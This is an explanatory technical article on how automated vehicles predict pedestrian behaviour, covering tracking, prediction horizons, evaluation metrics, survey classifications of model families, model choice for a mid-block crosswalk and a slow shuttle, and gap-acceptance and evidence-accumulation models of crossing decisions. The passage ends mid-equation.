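# Pedestrian behaviour models for automated vehicles and their use in motion planning

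## What a pedestrian model has to tell an automated vehicle

A pedestrian behaviour model is a computer model that predicts what a person on foot will do over the next few seconds. Automated vehicles, in which software does the steering and braking, need these predictions because they share streets with people and cannot stop instantly. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026), a paper on predicting crossings several seconds ahead, cites World Health Organization figures showing that pedestrians make up 23% of the 1.19 million people who die on the world's roads each year.

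The simplest models extend a person's present motion in a straight line. High-level behaviour models also represent the person's goals, decisions and reactions to traffic. An example can illustrate the benefit of this added detail. A car drives at 15.6 m/s (35 mph) towards an unsignalised crosswalk, a marked crossing without traffic lights, while a person 3 m from the kerb walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The car is the ego vehicle, the one that makes the predictions and plans its own motion. The setting comes from a virtual-reality experiment in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020), in which 30 people crossed a two-lane street 540 times in front of simulated automated cars.

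### From sensors to brakes

A chain of programs connects an automated vehicle's camera to its brakes. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), the second half of a survey, describes this chain as a stack. Sensing collects camera images and laser distance measurements. Detection finds the person in them, and recognition adds attributes such as posture or gestures. Tracking then links the detections from one frame to the next, so that the car has a position and a velocity for the same person.

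*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), a study from the car supplier Bosch, extracted more than 93,000 pedestrian tracks from 74 hours of driving in southern Germany. A neural network marked the pedestrians in the images, and matching laser points gave their distance. A Kalman filter then joined the points into tracks. It repeatedly extrapolates the person's position by a fraction of a second, compares the result with the next measurement and corrects its estimate.

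Tracking therefore already includes a small prediction, but it is purely kinematic and does not account for why the person moves. High-level models combine the track with other information that bears on the person's behaviour, such as where the kerb and the crosswalk are, which way the person is looking, and how fast the car is approaching. Their output goes to the planner, the program that chooses the car's speed. In the scheme that Herman and colleagues propose, the planner defines a comfort zone along the road ahead of the car and checks the probability that the pedestrian will be inside it at each future moment. If the probability is too high, the car slows down and the zone shrinks.

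The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian, shows that detecting a pedestrian is not enough to prevent a collision. Vinkestijn and You note that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 s before it.

### How far ahead the prediction must reach

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a and a time of v/a. From 15.6 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² takes about 24 m and 3.1 s, and braking at 3 m/s² takes about 41 m and 5.2 s. Jayaraman and colleagues gave these two braking rates to their "normal" and "defensive" simulated cars, which began to react to pedestrians at 30 m and 50 m. These stopping distances and times exclude any delay in the software or the brakes, and each half-second of delay adds nearly 8 m at this speed.

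The stopping distances determine how early the planner must decide whether to brake. If it waits until the last moment for a hard stop, the car is 24 m from the crosswalk and would cover that distance in 1.6 s at constant speed. A prediction of about 1.6 s is then enough to tell whether the person will be on the crosswalk when the car gets there. Herman and colleagues give a similar prediction horizon (the number of seconds predicted ahead) of 1 to 2 s for automatic emergency braking with kinematic models. For a gentle stop, the planner must decide 41 m from the crosswalk, so the prediction has to cover 2.6 s if the car drives on and up to 5.2 s if it brakes.

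Human drivers leave more room than they need to stop. Herman and colleagues examined 2,238 cases in which someone crossed in front of their test car, and measured the smallest time gap between car and pedestrian while the pedestrian was in the car's path. The median was 2.84 s. They set their comfort zone at 3 s, which is 47 m at the speed of our car, and concluded that an automated vehicle needs to predict at least that far ahead. Vinkestijn and You, who start from legal braking requirements and the reactions of a surprised driver, arrive at 2 to 4 s. Jayaraman and colleagues call for 5 to 10 s at higher speeds. These horizons differ mostly because some groups want the car to drive more smoothly than others do. Extrapolating a pedestrian's track is reliable for 1 to 2 s at best, so it can cover only the shortest of them. Near a crosswalk, where people turn, stop and start, Jayaraman and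 colleagues consider kinematic models unreliable beyond 1 s.

Research has still concentrated on the easier range. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that Vinkestijn and You counted, 14 test predictions more than 2 s ahead, and seven reach 4 s.

### The constant-velocity baseline and where it breaks

The constant-velocity baseline predicts that a pedestrian will keep their present speed and direction. The predicted position after t seconds is the present position plus t times the present velocity. For the person in our scene, the baseline predicts a position at the kerb after 2 s and 3 m into the road after 4 s.

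Two distance measures are used to score such a prediction. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the horizon. If the person stops at the kerb after all, the errors at 1, 2, 3 and 4 s are 0, 0, 1.5 and 3 m, so the ADE is 1.1 m and the FDE is 3 m.

The constant-velocity baseline predicts ordinary walking well. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) used the velocity from the last two observed positions to predict 4.8 s ahead. Across five public scenes, the average displacement error (ADE) was 0.39 m and the final displacement error (FDE) was 0.83 m, better than the neural networks of the time that also predicted a single path. However, those scenes were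 university campuses and pedestrian zones, where people seldom have to stop for a car. Specialised networks have since become more accurate even there. *TrajEvo* (2025), which uses a language model to evolve prediction rules, reports that a constant-velocity variant was still second best among the simple rules, but that the best neural networks beat all of them.

*Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (2019) lists four things a pedestrian at a kerb may do: walk on across the road, stop, remain standing, or start walking after standing. A constant-velocity model fits walking on and remaining standing, but it fails when a walking pedestrian stops or a standing one starts. The car's decision depends on those two moments.

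Keller and Gavrila (2014), in *Will the Pedestrian Cross?*, compared simple and elaborate predictors on people approaching a kerb. All did about equally well while the person walked steadily, and the elaborate ones did better only while the person was stopping. To examine why, Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, filmed four men in 58 staged approaches and fitted a model that could switch between walking and standing. With positions as its only input, the model on average gave standing the higher probability only after the man had reached the kerb. When they added the direction of his head, his distance from the kerb and how close he and the car would come if both carried on, the error of a one-second prediction fell by up to 0.39 m. Kooij and colleagues point out that 30 cm can decide whether a person is inside or outside the car's path.

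For a planner, the second failure is worse. Wrongly predicting that a pedestrian will keep walking causes some needless braking. But a person standing at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the baseline predicts that they will stay there. If they set off at 1.5 m/s, they are 3 m into the road two seconds later, where the baseline predicted nobody. Herman and colleagues show a case in which a pedestrian waits at the roadside while a car slows down to let them pass. A learned model that received only the pedestrian's past motion did not predict that they would start walking, whereas a version with a street map and the car's position soon predicted the crossing.

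The direction of a pedestrian's head can indicate an upcoming crossing earlier than movement towards the road does. Vinkestijn and You analysed PIE, a collection of dashcam recordings from Toronto. Four seconds before the event, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their heads turned towards the road, compared with 37% of those who did not cross. At that point, 38% of those who crossed and 30% of those who did not were moving towards the road, and this difference became clear only in the last two seconds.

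### Goal, crossing intent and crossing decision

Suppose the person in our scene wants to catch a bus on the far side of the road. Their goal is the bus stop, the place they are heading for. Their crossing intent is the desire to cross at this crosswalk, now or later. Their crossing decision is the choice to step out now, before this car passes. A person can keep the same goal and intent for half a minute while rejecting several gaps in traffic.

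The literature often calls all of these "intention". Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that "intention prediction" and "action prediction" were about equally common in paper titles and texts, and that with few exceptions both meant predicting whether the person would actually cross. They distinguish intention, a state of mind, from action, the visible crossing, but they also write of a pedestrian's "ultimate intention (or goal)". *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) defines crossing intention as the internal decision to cross and distinguishes it from future presence on the road. That definition covers both the standing wish to cross and the choice to cross at a given moment. Anyone comparing models has to check the labels in the training data, because it isn't clear from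 a paper's title what its model predicts.

For the PIE dataset, human viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. By Rasouli and Kotseruba's count, 1,285 pedestrians had crossing intent according to the viewers' scores, while 499 crossed in front of the recording car. Some of the others may have crossed elsewhere or later, since the viewers were judging whether pedestrians wanted to cross the street at any point along it. Still, a car that braked for everyone with crossing intent would brake for about two and a half people for each one who stepped out in front of it.

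Intent and decision also respond to different things. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained the same models to predict intent and crossing, and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the right cases first. One leading model's score on crossings fell from 0.95 when the recording car stood still to 0.16 when it drove faster than 30 km/h, while its score on intent stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 at all speeds. Part of the fall is due to the rarity of crossings at the highest speeds (25 of 692 samples), since rare events lower this score. But we would also expect this pattern if an approaching car affects when people cross much more than whether they want to.

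### Several futures, and how to score them

While the person is still 3 m from the kerb, no model can predict with certainty whether they will stop or cross, and a single predicted path hides this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they stop at the kerb and a 40% chance that they walk on. The weighted average of the two paths puts them 1.2 m into the road after 4 s, where they would not be in either case. A multimodal prediction keeps the paths separate and gives each a probability, so the planner can weigh a likely stop against a less likely but more serious crossing.

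Displacement errors are a poor measure of predictions that include several possible futures. Herman and colleagues built a toy example of a pedestrian near a zebra crossing with three possible futures. The correct three-way prediction had a mean average displacement error (ADE) of 3.2 m, while a worse prediction that merged the three into one scored better, at 2.6 m. Researchers therefore often draw 20 paths from a model and count only the closest, which gives minADE and minFDE (the final displacement error). In Schöller and colleagues' tests, the constant-velocity model with random changes of direction added had a minADE of 0.28 m and a minFDE of 0.56 m. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports 0.22 m and 0.32 m for a recent language-based model on the same family of recordings.

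Scoring a model on the best of its 20 predicted paths is generous, because a planner can't know in advance which path will be best. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) rescored one published model on the average of its 20 paths instead. On one scene, the model's ADE rose from 0.35 m to 1.47 m.

Whether someone will cross at all is a yes-or-no question, so it needs other measures. Suppose 100 people approach the crosswalk and 20 step out in front of the car. A model flags 25 of the 100 as crossers, and 15 of those 25 cross.

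- Precision is the share of flagged people who cross: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of crossers whom the model flagged: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a model that never predicts a crossing would be right 80% of the time. One retrained model in Vinkestijn and You's tests predicted almost no crossings at four seconds and was still 70% accurate, but its F1 score was 0.26. Their own best system had an F1 score of 0.78 at one second and 0.66 at four seconds on the Toronto recordings.

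F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is unsuitable for motion planning. Missing a crosser can end in a collision, while a false alarm causes a short delay or a jolt, whose severity depends on the prediction horizon. Herman and colleagues accept false alarms in 2.5% of the harmless cases at one second, when the car would have to brake hard, and in 15% at four seconds, when easing off is enough. The model in the example raises false alarms for 10 of the 80 people who do not cross, or 12.5%. By these limits, it would be suitable for slowing down early but not for triggering an emergency stop.

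## How the surveys sort the models, and how to choose among them

Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, counted 4,972 publications from 2020 to 2025 on predicting people's paths. Surveys sort pedestrian models into families. An engineer can often tell from a model's family which inputs it needs, how far ahead it can predict and how it is likely to fail.

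### Sorting by what the model includes

Camara and colleagues order the models by how much of the pedestrian's situation they include. For a pedestrian who wants to catch a bus, the simplest models take the bus stop as an input and only compute the walk there. People usually set off in the direction they are facing and turn gradually, rather than turning on the spot and then walking straight. A model can reproduce this curve by minimising a cost function of travel time, speed and acceleration. With a map, it can add a detour around a parked van and a stop at the kerb.

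The car usually does not know where a pedestrian is going, so models that treat the goal as unknown estimate from the person's first steps how likely each destination is, and weight the predicted paths accordingly. Event models use typical sequences of behaviour, such as a glance at the traffic followed by a step off the kerb. Other models adjust the prediction for factors such as the pedestrian's age, whether they are using a phone and whether they are with friends.

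All of these models treat the pedestrian as alone in the street. Interaction models add other people and vehicles. Some represent each person separately, while others treat a crowd as a fluid with an average speed, an approach better suited to evacuation planning than to driving. Camara and colleagues also class gap-acceptance models as interaction models. These give the probability that a pedestrian starts to cross in a given gap, which is the time the next vehicle needs to reach the pedestrian's crossing line.

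Game-theoretic models also account for each side predicting the other. The person may step out because they expect the car to brake, and the car may brake because its planner predicts that they will step out. These models use a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. This replaces an endless chain of the person's beliefs about the car, their beliefs about what the car predicts they will do, and so on. A crossing can have more than one equilibrium: the car yields and the person goes, or the person waits and the car goes. The model then needs a rule for choosing between them. Signalling models add deliberate messages, such as a hand gesture or a light display on the car.

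### What each automation level requires

Camara and colleagues link their classification to the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels of driving automation. Each level needs the models in its own row and all the rows above it.

| SAE level | Role of the driver | Pedestrian models added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives; the system warns or briefly intervenes | Sensing |
| 1 | Shares control with the system | Detection |
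| 2 | Supervises all the time | Recognition and tracking |
| 3 | May look away, but must be ready to take over | Walking and behaviour prediction, with known and unknown goals |
| 4 | Not needed within set areas or conditions | Events, pedestrian class, interaction, game theory and signalling |
| 5 | Never needed | Extreme robustness and reliability |

The lower rows are only a rough guide. Automatic emergency braking fits the description of level 0, but it needs detection and tracking, which the mapping adds at levels 1 and 2. The upper rows are more useful, as a checklist of what a vehicle without a driver has to handle. They do not determine which models a particular vehicle needs, because the SAE levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not the street or the speed. For example, a shuttle at little more than walking pace and a car at 15.6 m/s can both be level 4.

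### Sorting by how the model computes

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts the models by their method of calculation. Physics-based models predict movement with explicit equations of motion, and the constant-velocity baseline is the simplest of them. Pattern-based models learn typical movements from recorded tracks, usually with a neural network. Planning-based models assume that the person has a goal and calculate how they would reach it.

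Rudenko and colleagues classify models by method and record separately which cues they use, such as the person's posture, other people or a map, so a physics-based model can be quite elaborate. They class the model by Kooij and colleagues as physics-based, although it also uses head direction and the approaching car, whereas Camara and colleagues list it among the event models. Rudenko and colleagues report that in a live demonstration in 2014, the model's predictions could have triggered an evasive manoeuvre up to 1 s earlier than those of a plain Kalman filter. At 15.6 m/s, a car covers almost 16 m in that time.

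Physics-based models need little or no training data and run fast, and an engineer can follow their calculations. Because their equations leave out most of the wider scene, they work best over short horizons and in fairly open spaces. Pattern-based models can predict further ahead where people move in complicated ways, if there are plenty of recordings from that kind of place, but they may fail elsewhere. Planning-based models need a map and a set of possible goals. With both, they tend to predict better over long horizons than physics-based models, and they transfer to new places better than pattern-based ones. But their running time generally grows exponentially with the number of people, the size of the area and the horizon.

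Two other reviews focus on cues. Ridel and colleagues (2018) asked how to infer whether a pedestrian intends to cross. According to Rudenko and colleagues, that review built on a scheme with four kinds of model, which use the person's motion alone, psychological knowledge (such as how likely people are to slow down), head direction, or a map of the surroundings. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2019) asked what influences pedestrians, and the larger surveys cite them on demographics, group size, weather, time of day and social roles. These two reviews are more useful for choosing a crossing model's inputs, while Rudenko and colleagues' survey is more useful for choosing its method.

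Pattern-based models have since come to dominate. *Mapping the Urban Mobility Intelligence Frontier* (2025), an analysis of the research literature, dates the change to 2016, when a neural network called Social-LSTM replaced handcrafted rules for how people in a crowd affect each other. Some newer surveys therefore subdivide the networks. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a survey by Zhang and Berger that groups networks by whether they predict a path, an intention or both. The distinction matters for motion planning because a probability of crossing does not give the person's position at each moment.

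### Which of the earlier verdicts still hold

In 2020, Camara and colleagues considered models of walking to a known goal well understood but of limited use on real roads, where the goal is usually unknown and the surroundings move. Predicting how people move when their goals are unknown was an open problem and remains one. Many newer networks first estimate a person's destination and then predict the path to it. Finet and colleagues point out that such predictions depend heavily on how accurate the estimated destination is.

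In 2019, Rudenko and colleagues asked whether the tests of prediction models were good enough, whether all methods had become equally good, and whether motion prediction was solved. They answered no to the first two and considered prediction solved only for specific uses, in particular basic emergency braking. Finet and colleagues found all three questions still largely open in 2025. However, their review of 203 papers left out work on driving and covered only methods tested on the five scenes that Schöller and colleagues used for the constant-velocity baseline.

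*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for vehicles, arguing that a better prediction score does not necessarily make the whole vehicle better. The usual tests supply perfect tracks, whereas a real car's tracks contain errors. The tests also do not check whether the planner can use the predictions. Accuracy often drops in places unlike those in the training data. A high score in a published comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a particular vehicle.

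The 2020 survey also found that the algorithms used hardly any psychological knowledge about pedestrians. Older people, for example, walk more slowly and wait for longer gaps in traffic, but vehicle software did not yet use this. Other findings are hard to turn into a rule. Camara and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues in which men listening to music crossed more cautiously than undistracted men, and another study in which people distracted by electronic devices crossed faster and less safely.

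Some of these findings have become algorithms, mainly in simulators. In *VLM-VPI* (2026), one AI model interprets the camera image, another predicts whether the pedestrian will yield, and a controller applies different braking margins for children, adults and older people. In 112 simulated scenarios, the system classified the pedestrian's intent correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a rule-based method. This result does not show whether a car can judge age reliably enough on a real street. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) note that most theory-based models still cover only the choice between going and waiting on a single lane. Their simulated pedestrian has human-like limits on perception, thinking and movement, and can also handle several lanes and heavy traffic.

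Models of how pedestrians and vehicles affect each other were at an early stage in 2020, partly because researchers had few recordings of such encounters. Since then, neural networks have quickly become better at representing how pedestrians influence one another. Encounters with automated vehicles are less well studied. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) finds that research still lacks comparisons of how people respond to automated and human-driven vehicles. A model fitted to ordinary traffic may therefore predict people's reactions to a driverless car poorly.

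Camara and colleagues objected to neural networks because they need a lot of computation and because their lack of transparency makes it hard to establish why a vehicle hit someone and who is liable. The first objection is now weaker for small networks. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) describes a crossing predictor that needs only the pedestrian's position in the image, the car's speed and the camera images, and has the lowest total computing time of the leading models. The paper also reports that methods which generate future video frames take more than 100 ms, during which our car travels 1.6 m.

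Finet and colleagues consider large language models too computationally demanding for much real-time use and weak at geometry, so they see them as an addition to other predictors. Developers can avoid running a large model in real time by using it before the car drives. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists studies that use such models to label data or to train a smaller network.

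The objection about transparency still holds. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) notes that learned models capture more complex behaviour than rule-based ones but often provide no explanation for it. One response is to combine the two, as Camara and colleagues recommended. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* describes some combinations in which explicit rules override a network's implausible predictions. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) cites a combined model by Chen and colleagues whose error at the end of the predicted path was 11% lower than that of purely learned models.

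### Comparing the families

The table compares typical members of each family, with approximate horizons. Camara and colleagues put short-term models at 1 to 2 s and long-term models at 5 to 6 s. A hybrid automaton switches between a few states, such as walking and waiting, each with its own equation of motion. In a social-force model, goals attract the pedestrian, while obstacles and other people repel them.

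| Family | Inputs | Usable horizon | Data needed | Computing cost | Does the vehicle's own action change the prediction? | Can an engineer trace an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Position and velocity | 1–2 s | None | Very low | No | Yes |
| Gap acceptance | Gap; often waiting time, age or group size | One crossing decision, a few seconds ahead | Hundreds of accepted and rejected gaps | Very low | Yes, through the gap | Yes, to a single factor |
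| Hybrid automaton | Track, kerb and crosswalk; often the gap | About 5 s with a good rule for crossing | Hundreds of tracked crossings | Low | Yes, if the gap is an input | Yes, to a state or a switch |
| Goal-directed planning | Track, map and possible goals | 5–6 s, sometimes longer | A map; recordings if the model learns people's preferences | High with many people or goals | Usually not | Mostly, to a goal or a cost |
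| Social force | Positions and goals of everyone nearby | 1–2 s, longer in open spaces | Some tracks, to set the forces | Low to moderate | Yes, if the vehicle exerts a force | Yes, to a force |
| Learned network | Tracks; often images, posture, a map or the car's speed | 1–5 s | Thousands of examples from similar places | Moderate to high | Only if its planned motion is an input | Rarely |
| Game theory | Positions, speeds, options and preferences of both sides | One encounter, a few seconds | Experiments or recordings that reveal preferences | High unless each side has few options | Yes | Yes in small models |

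The last two columns deserve more weight than published comparisons usually give them. An engineer can compensate for a somewhat short prediction horizon by widening a safety margin. But a planner cannot compare two courses of action using predictions that don't depend on what the vehicle does, and if nobody can trace an error, the only remedy is to collect more data and retrain the model.

### A car at a mid-block crossing

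Suppose the crosswalk in our example lies mid-block, between two junctions. The planner needs to predict whether the person will step out before the car passes; their exact destination hardly matters. For a gentle stop, it needs this prediction 3 to 5 s ahead.

The car's speed affects whether a pedestrian will cross in front of it. When the car is 62 m away, the gap is 4 s at 15.6 m/s but 6 s at 10.4 m/s, and someone who would refuse the first gap might accept the second. A planner choosing between the two speeds therefore needs a separate prediction for each, but constant-velocity and most goal-directed models give the same prediction for both.

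Many crossing networks have a less obvious version of this problem. The network by Landry and Akhloufi predicts whether the pedestrian will cross 1 to 2 s later. In doing so, it also forecasts the car's own speed, which the planner is supposed to choose. Human drivers also often brake because someone is about to cross. A network trained on recordings of their driving may learn to treat braking as a sign of a crossing, and so predict one whenever the car slows for some other reason.

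The best starting point for this car is a hybrid automaton with a gap-acceptance rule at the kerb. It covers the required horizon, responds to the car's speed and lets an engineer see whether an error came from the track, the gap or the rule. The constant-velocity baseline can run alongside it as an independent trigger for emergency braking. A learned network is worth adding if head direction and posture improve predictions on local recordings. A game-theoretic model is worth using where drivers and pedestrians often negotiate over who goes first, because the gap rule does not represent what the pedestrian expects the car to do.

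### A slow shuttle in a pedestrian street

A shuttle moving at 3 m/s and braking gently at 1.5 m/s² stops within 3 m and 2 s, so even a short-range model can provide most of the warning the shuttle needs to avoid a collision. Gap-acceptance models are less suitable here, because people may walk in front of the shuttle from any direction and there is no kerb at which they decide to cross.

The main difficulty is the number of people. If 20 people near the shuttle have three possible goals each, a model that predicts each person separately has 60 paths to compute. A model that covers every combination of their goals has 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Separate predictions take far less computation, but they leave out how people make room for each other and for the shuttle. The planner may then treat every route as blocked and stop the shuttle. Roboticists call this the freezing robot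 problem.

A social-force model is a reasonable compromise because it can represent people moving aside for the shuttle with a manageable amount of computation. The planner should still keep enough distance to stop if someone does not move. If the shuttle can choose its way around groups, goal-directed predictions for a few people further ahead may also help. Rudenko and colleagues consider predictions of 15 to 20 s desirable for planning a robot's route, though much harder to make.

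Shared spaces have been studied less than crosswalks. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, note that the few real-world datasets are small and that most simulator studies have people and vehicles meet at right angles. In their virtual-reality experiment, shuttles approached at 45°, 90° and 135°. Giving a learned network the pedestrian's eye gaze and details of the situation, such as the approach angle and whether the shuttle yielded, reduced the final displacement error (FDE) by 8.5%.

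A real shuttle would have to rely on head direction, because eye-tracking data are rarely available outside experiments. Li and colleagues found that, at sharp angles, gaze contains information that head direction misses, so the gain on the street would probably be smaller. For a first deployment, an operator could use the social-force model while recording encounters along the route, and switch to a learned model only if it predicts those encounters better.

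## Estimating whether a pedestrian will accept a gap in traffic

The gap-acceptance rule at the kerb treats each gap as a yes-or-no choice. The person either starts crossing before the next vehicle arrives, or lets it pass and considers the gap behind it. The standard model is logistic regression, which adds up everything that favours or discourages crossing into a score z and converts the score into a probability p:

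p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = −5 + 1.2 × gap in seconds

The coefficients −5 and 1.2 are illustrative. The score is the log-odds of crossing, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of crossing. For a gap of 3 s, the score is −5 + 1.2 × 3 = −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%. The probability rises to 45% for a gap of 4 s and 73% for 5 s. The critical gap, which half of the pedestrians would accept, is 4.2 s. Each extra second multiplies the odds of crossing by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

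An engineer fits the coefficients to a real crossing by recording every gap that pedestrians faced, marking each as accepted or rejected, and finding the coefficients that make those choices most probable. Waiting time, age and other factors enter the score as further terms. A support-vector machine is another way to separate accepted from rejected gaps, and the hybrid automaton in the next section uses one.

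The probability applies to a whole gap, so software that updates many times a second can easily misapply it. For a 3 s gap, one pedestrian in five should cross. If a simulation makes a new random draw every tenth of a second as the car approaches, 75% will step out within the first second. The simulation should make one draw per gap, or use a model that also predicts when people set off.

### What shifts the curve

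Pedestrians respond to a car's distance as well as to the gap, so slowing down may influence them less than the longer gap alone would. If only the gap mattered, the illustrative probability of crossing would rise from 45% to 90% when our car slows from 15.6 to 10.4 m/s at 62 m, which lengthens the gap from 4 to 6 s. In *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people computer-generated videos of a car approaching at a constant 20, 40 or 60 km/h. The participants pressed one key to cross and another to wait. When the car was 5 s away, they chose to cross in 76% of trials at 60 km/h (83 m away) but in only 34% at 20 km/h (28 m away). On the illustrative curve, a difference this large corresponds to about 1.5 s of extra gap.

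Pedestrians accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars, which is dangerous because those cars would hit them hardest. This seems to be partly because people can see a car's distance at a glance but have to watch it move to judge when it will arrive. They may also misjudge arrival times. *Wait or cross* (2026), a paper on crossing in front of automated truck platoons, summarises two video experiments by Petzoldt (2014) with 53 and 44 participants. Participants thought that faster cars would take longer to arrive than slower cars with the same time gap. Speed had less effect on their choices once Petzoldt accounted for these estimates.

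In *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021) estimated how much pedestrians rely on distance when judging a gap. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets decided when to cross in front of a car approaching at 25 or 50 km/h. In the best-fitting model, people acted on a weighted gap, which is a quarter of the true time gap plus three quarters of the time the car would need at a typical 50 km/h. When our car slows down at 62 m, the true gap grows by 2 s but the weighted gap by only 0.5 s. On the illustrative curve, that would raise the probability of crossing from 45% to about 60%, whereas the full 2 s would raise it to 90%. The exact weight is uncertain because several of the model's parameters can compensate for each other. Still, a planner that uses only the time gap may expect a pedestrian to cross when they're going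 to wait.

Visible braking and signals also encourage people to cross. In the same experiment, people set off earlier when the car braked harder and stopped 8 m away rather than 4 m. In the fitted model, braking has an effect beyond that of the longer gap it produces. For our car at 62 m, braking at 3 m/s² would count as about 0.45 s of extra gap. In a second experiment, a triple flash of the headlights, a common way to give way in Britain, counted as 0.94 s. If the car keeps a constant speed, people are less likely to cross in front of a slow one than a fast one with the same gap. But a low speed can also encourage crossing, because pedestrians often take it as a sign of yielding when the car is near the crosswalk, as Wang and colleagues note.

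The number of lanes matters because a wider road takes longer to cross. At 1.31 m/s, the walking speed in the headset experiment, a 3.5 m lane takes 2.7 s and a two-lane road of 5.85 m takes 4.5 s. Theisen and colleagues suggest this is why their participants, who faced two lanes, were slightly more cautious than people in earlier studies with one lane. On wider roads, people tend to cross all the lanes in one go when traffic is light, but in dense traffic they often cross lane by lane and wait in between. They then accept a separate gap in each lane, so a model that requires one long gap across the whole road will miss these crossings.

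Kadali and colleagues (2015) filmed 384 pedestrians at a mid-block crosswalk on a six-lane road in Mumbai, in a study also summarised in *Wait or cross*. Older people were more likely to choose longer gaps, while people in larger groups and those who crossed lane by lane accepted shorter ones. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, an experiment with 36 people and 860 crossing decisions, found that the odds of crossing were 4.6 times as high when another person was walking. A police presence cut the odds to a third, and an urgent task multiplied them by 1.8. The presence of a mother with a child made no measurable difference.

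These effects are large enough to change a planner's decision, but they were measured on different roads, in different countries and with different tasks. An engineer can use them to choose which terms to include in a model, and should estimate the coefficients from local recordings.

### Whether waiting makes people accept shorter gaps

Studies disagree on whether pedestrians accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. Many researchers assume they do, because people become impatient. Wang and colleagues treat this as an established finding, and their simulated pedestrian eventually accepts a gap of a size it refused at first. In Mumbai, the accepted gap became shorter as waiting time increased. But *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) reports the opposite. For a gap of 3 s, the probability of crossing was about 42% higher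 among people who had waited 10 s than among those who had waited 30 s. The paper attributes this to people in a hurry taking an early short gap, which leaves the more cautious ones at the kerb.

This sorting can greatly reduce a group's acceptance rate even if no individual's behaviour changes. Suppose half of the pedestrians are bold and accept a 3 s gap 40% of the time, while the other half are cautious and accept it 5% of the time. Together, they accept the first such gap in 22.5% of cases. After three such gaps, most of the bold pedestrians have crossed, and the rest make up a fifth of those still waiting. Those still waiting accept the next 3 s gap in 12% of cases.

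A bias in the other direction could explain the Mumbai result. Kadali and colleagues modelled the size of accepted gaps. In heavy traffic, people wait longer and see fewer long gaps, so the gaps they accept may be shorter even if their standards haven't changed. To separate impatience from these two effects, researchers need to record rejected gaps too and compare the same person's choices over time. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) still calls it unclear how people decide in a stream of traffic.

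To predict whether a stranger at the kerb will cross, it is enough to know how acceptance changes with waiting time at that crossing, without knowing why. The reason matters when the car's own behaviour determines how long someone waits. If acceptance falls because bolder pedestrians cross first, making one person wait longer will not make them more cautious, and it may make them impatient. A cautious designer would therefore not let a long wait lower the predicted probability of crossing. In practice, the car often doesn't know the waiting time, because the person was already standing there when its sensors detected them.

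### Predicting when the pedestrian sets off

Pekkanen and colleagues point out that a logistic model gives one decision per gap but not when the pedestrian makes it. Timing can determine whether an accepted gap is safe. A pedestrian who sets off at once in a 4 s gap clears a 3.5 m lane with 1.3 s to spare, but one who sets off 1.2 s later has only 0.1 s left. In Theisen and colleagues' experiment, people took about 0.8 to 1.0 s to decide when the car was 2 to 3 s away, and 1.2 to 1.5 s when it was 5 to 6 s away and the decision was harder. With longer gaps, the choice became obvious again and they decided faster.

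Evidence-accumulation models reproduce this process. The simulated pedestrian keeps a running total A of the evidence for crossing, and sets off when A reaches a threshold. In Pekkanen and colleagues' version, the total changes according to

dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + noise

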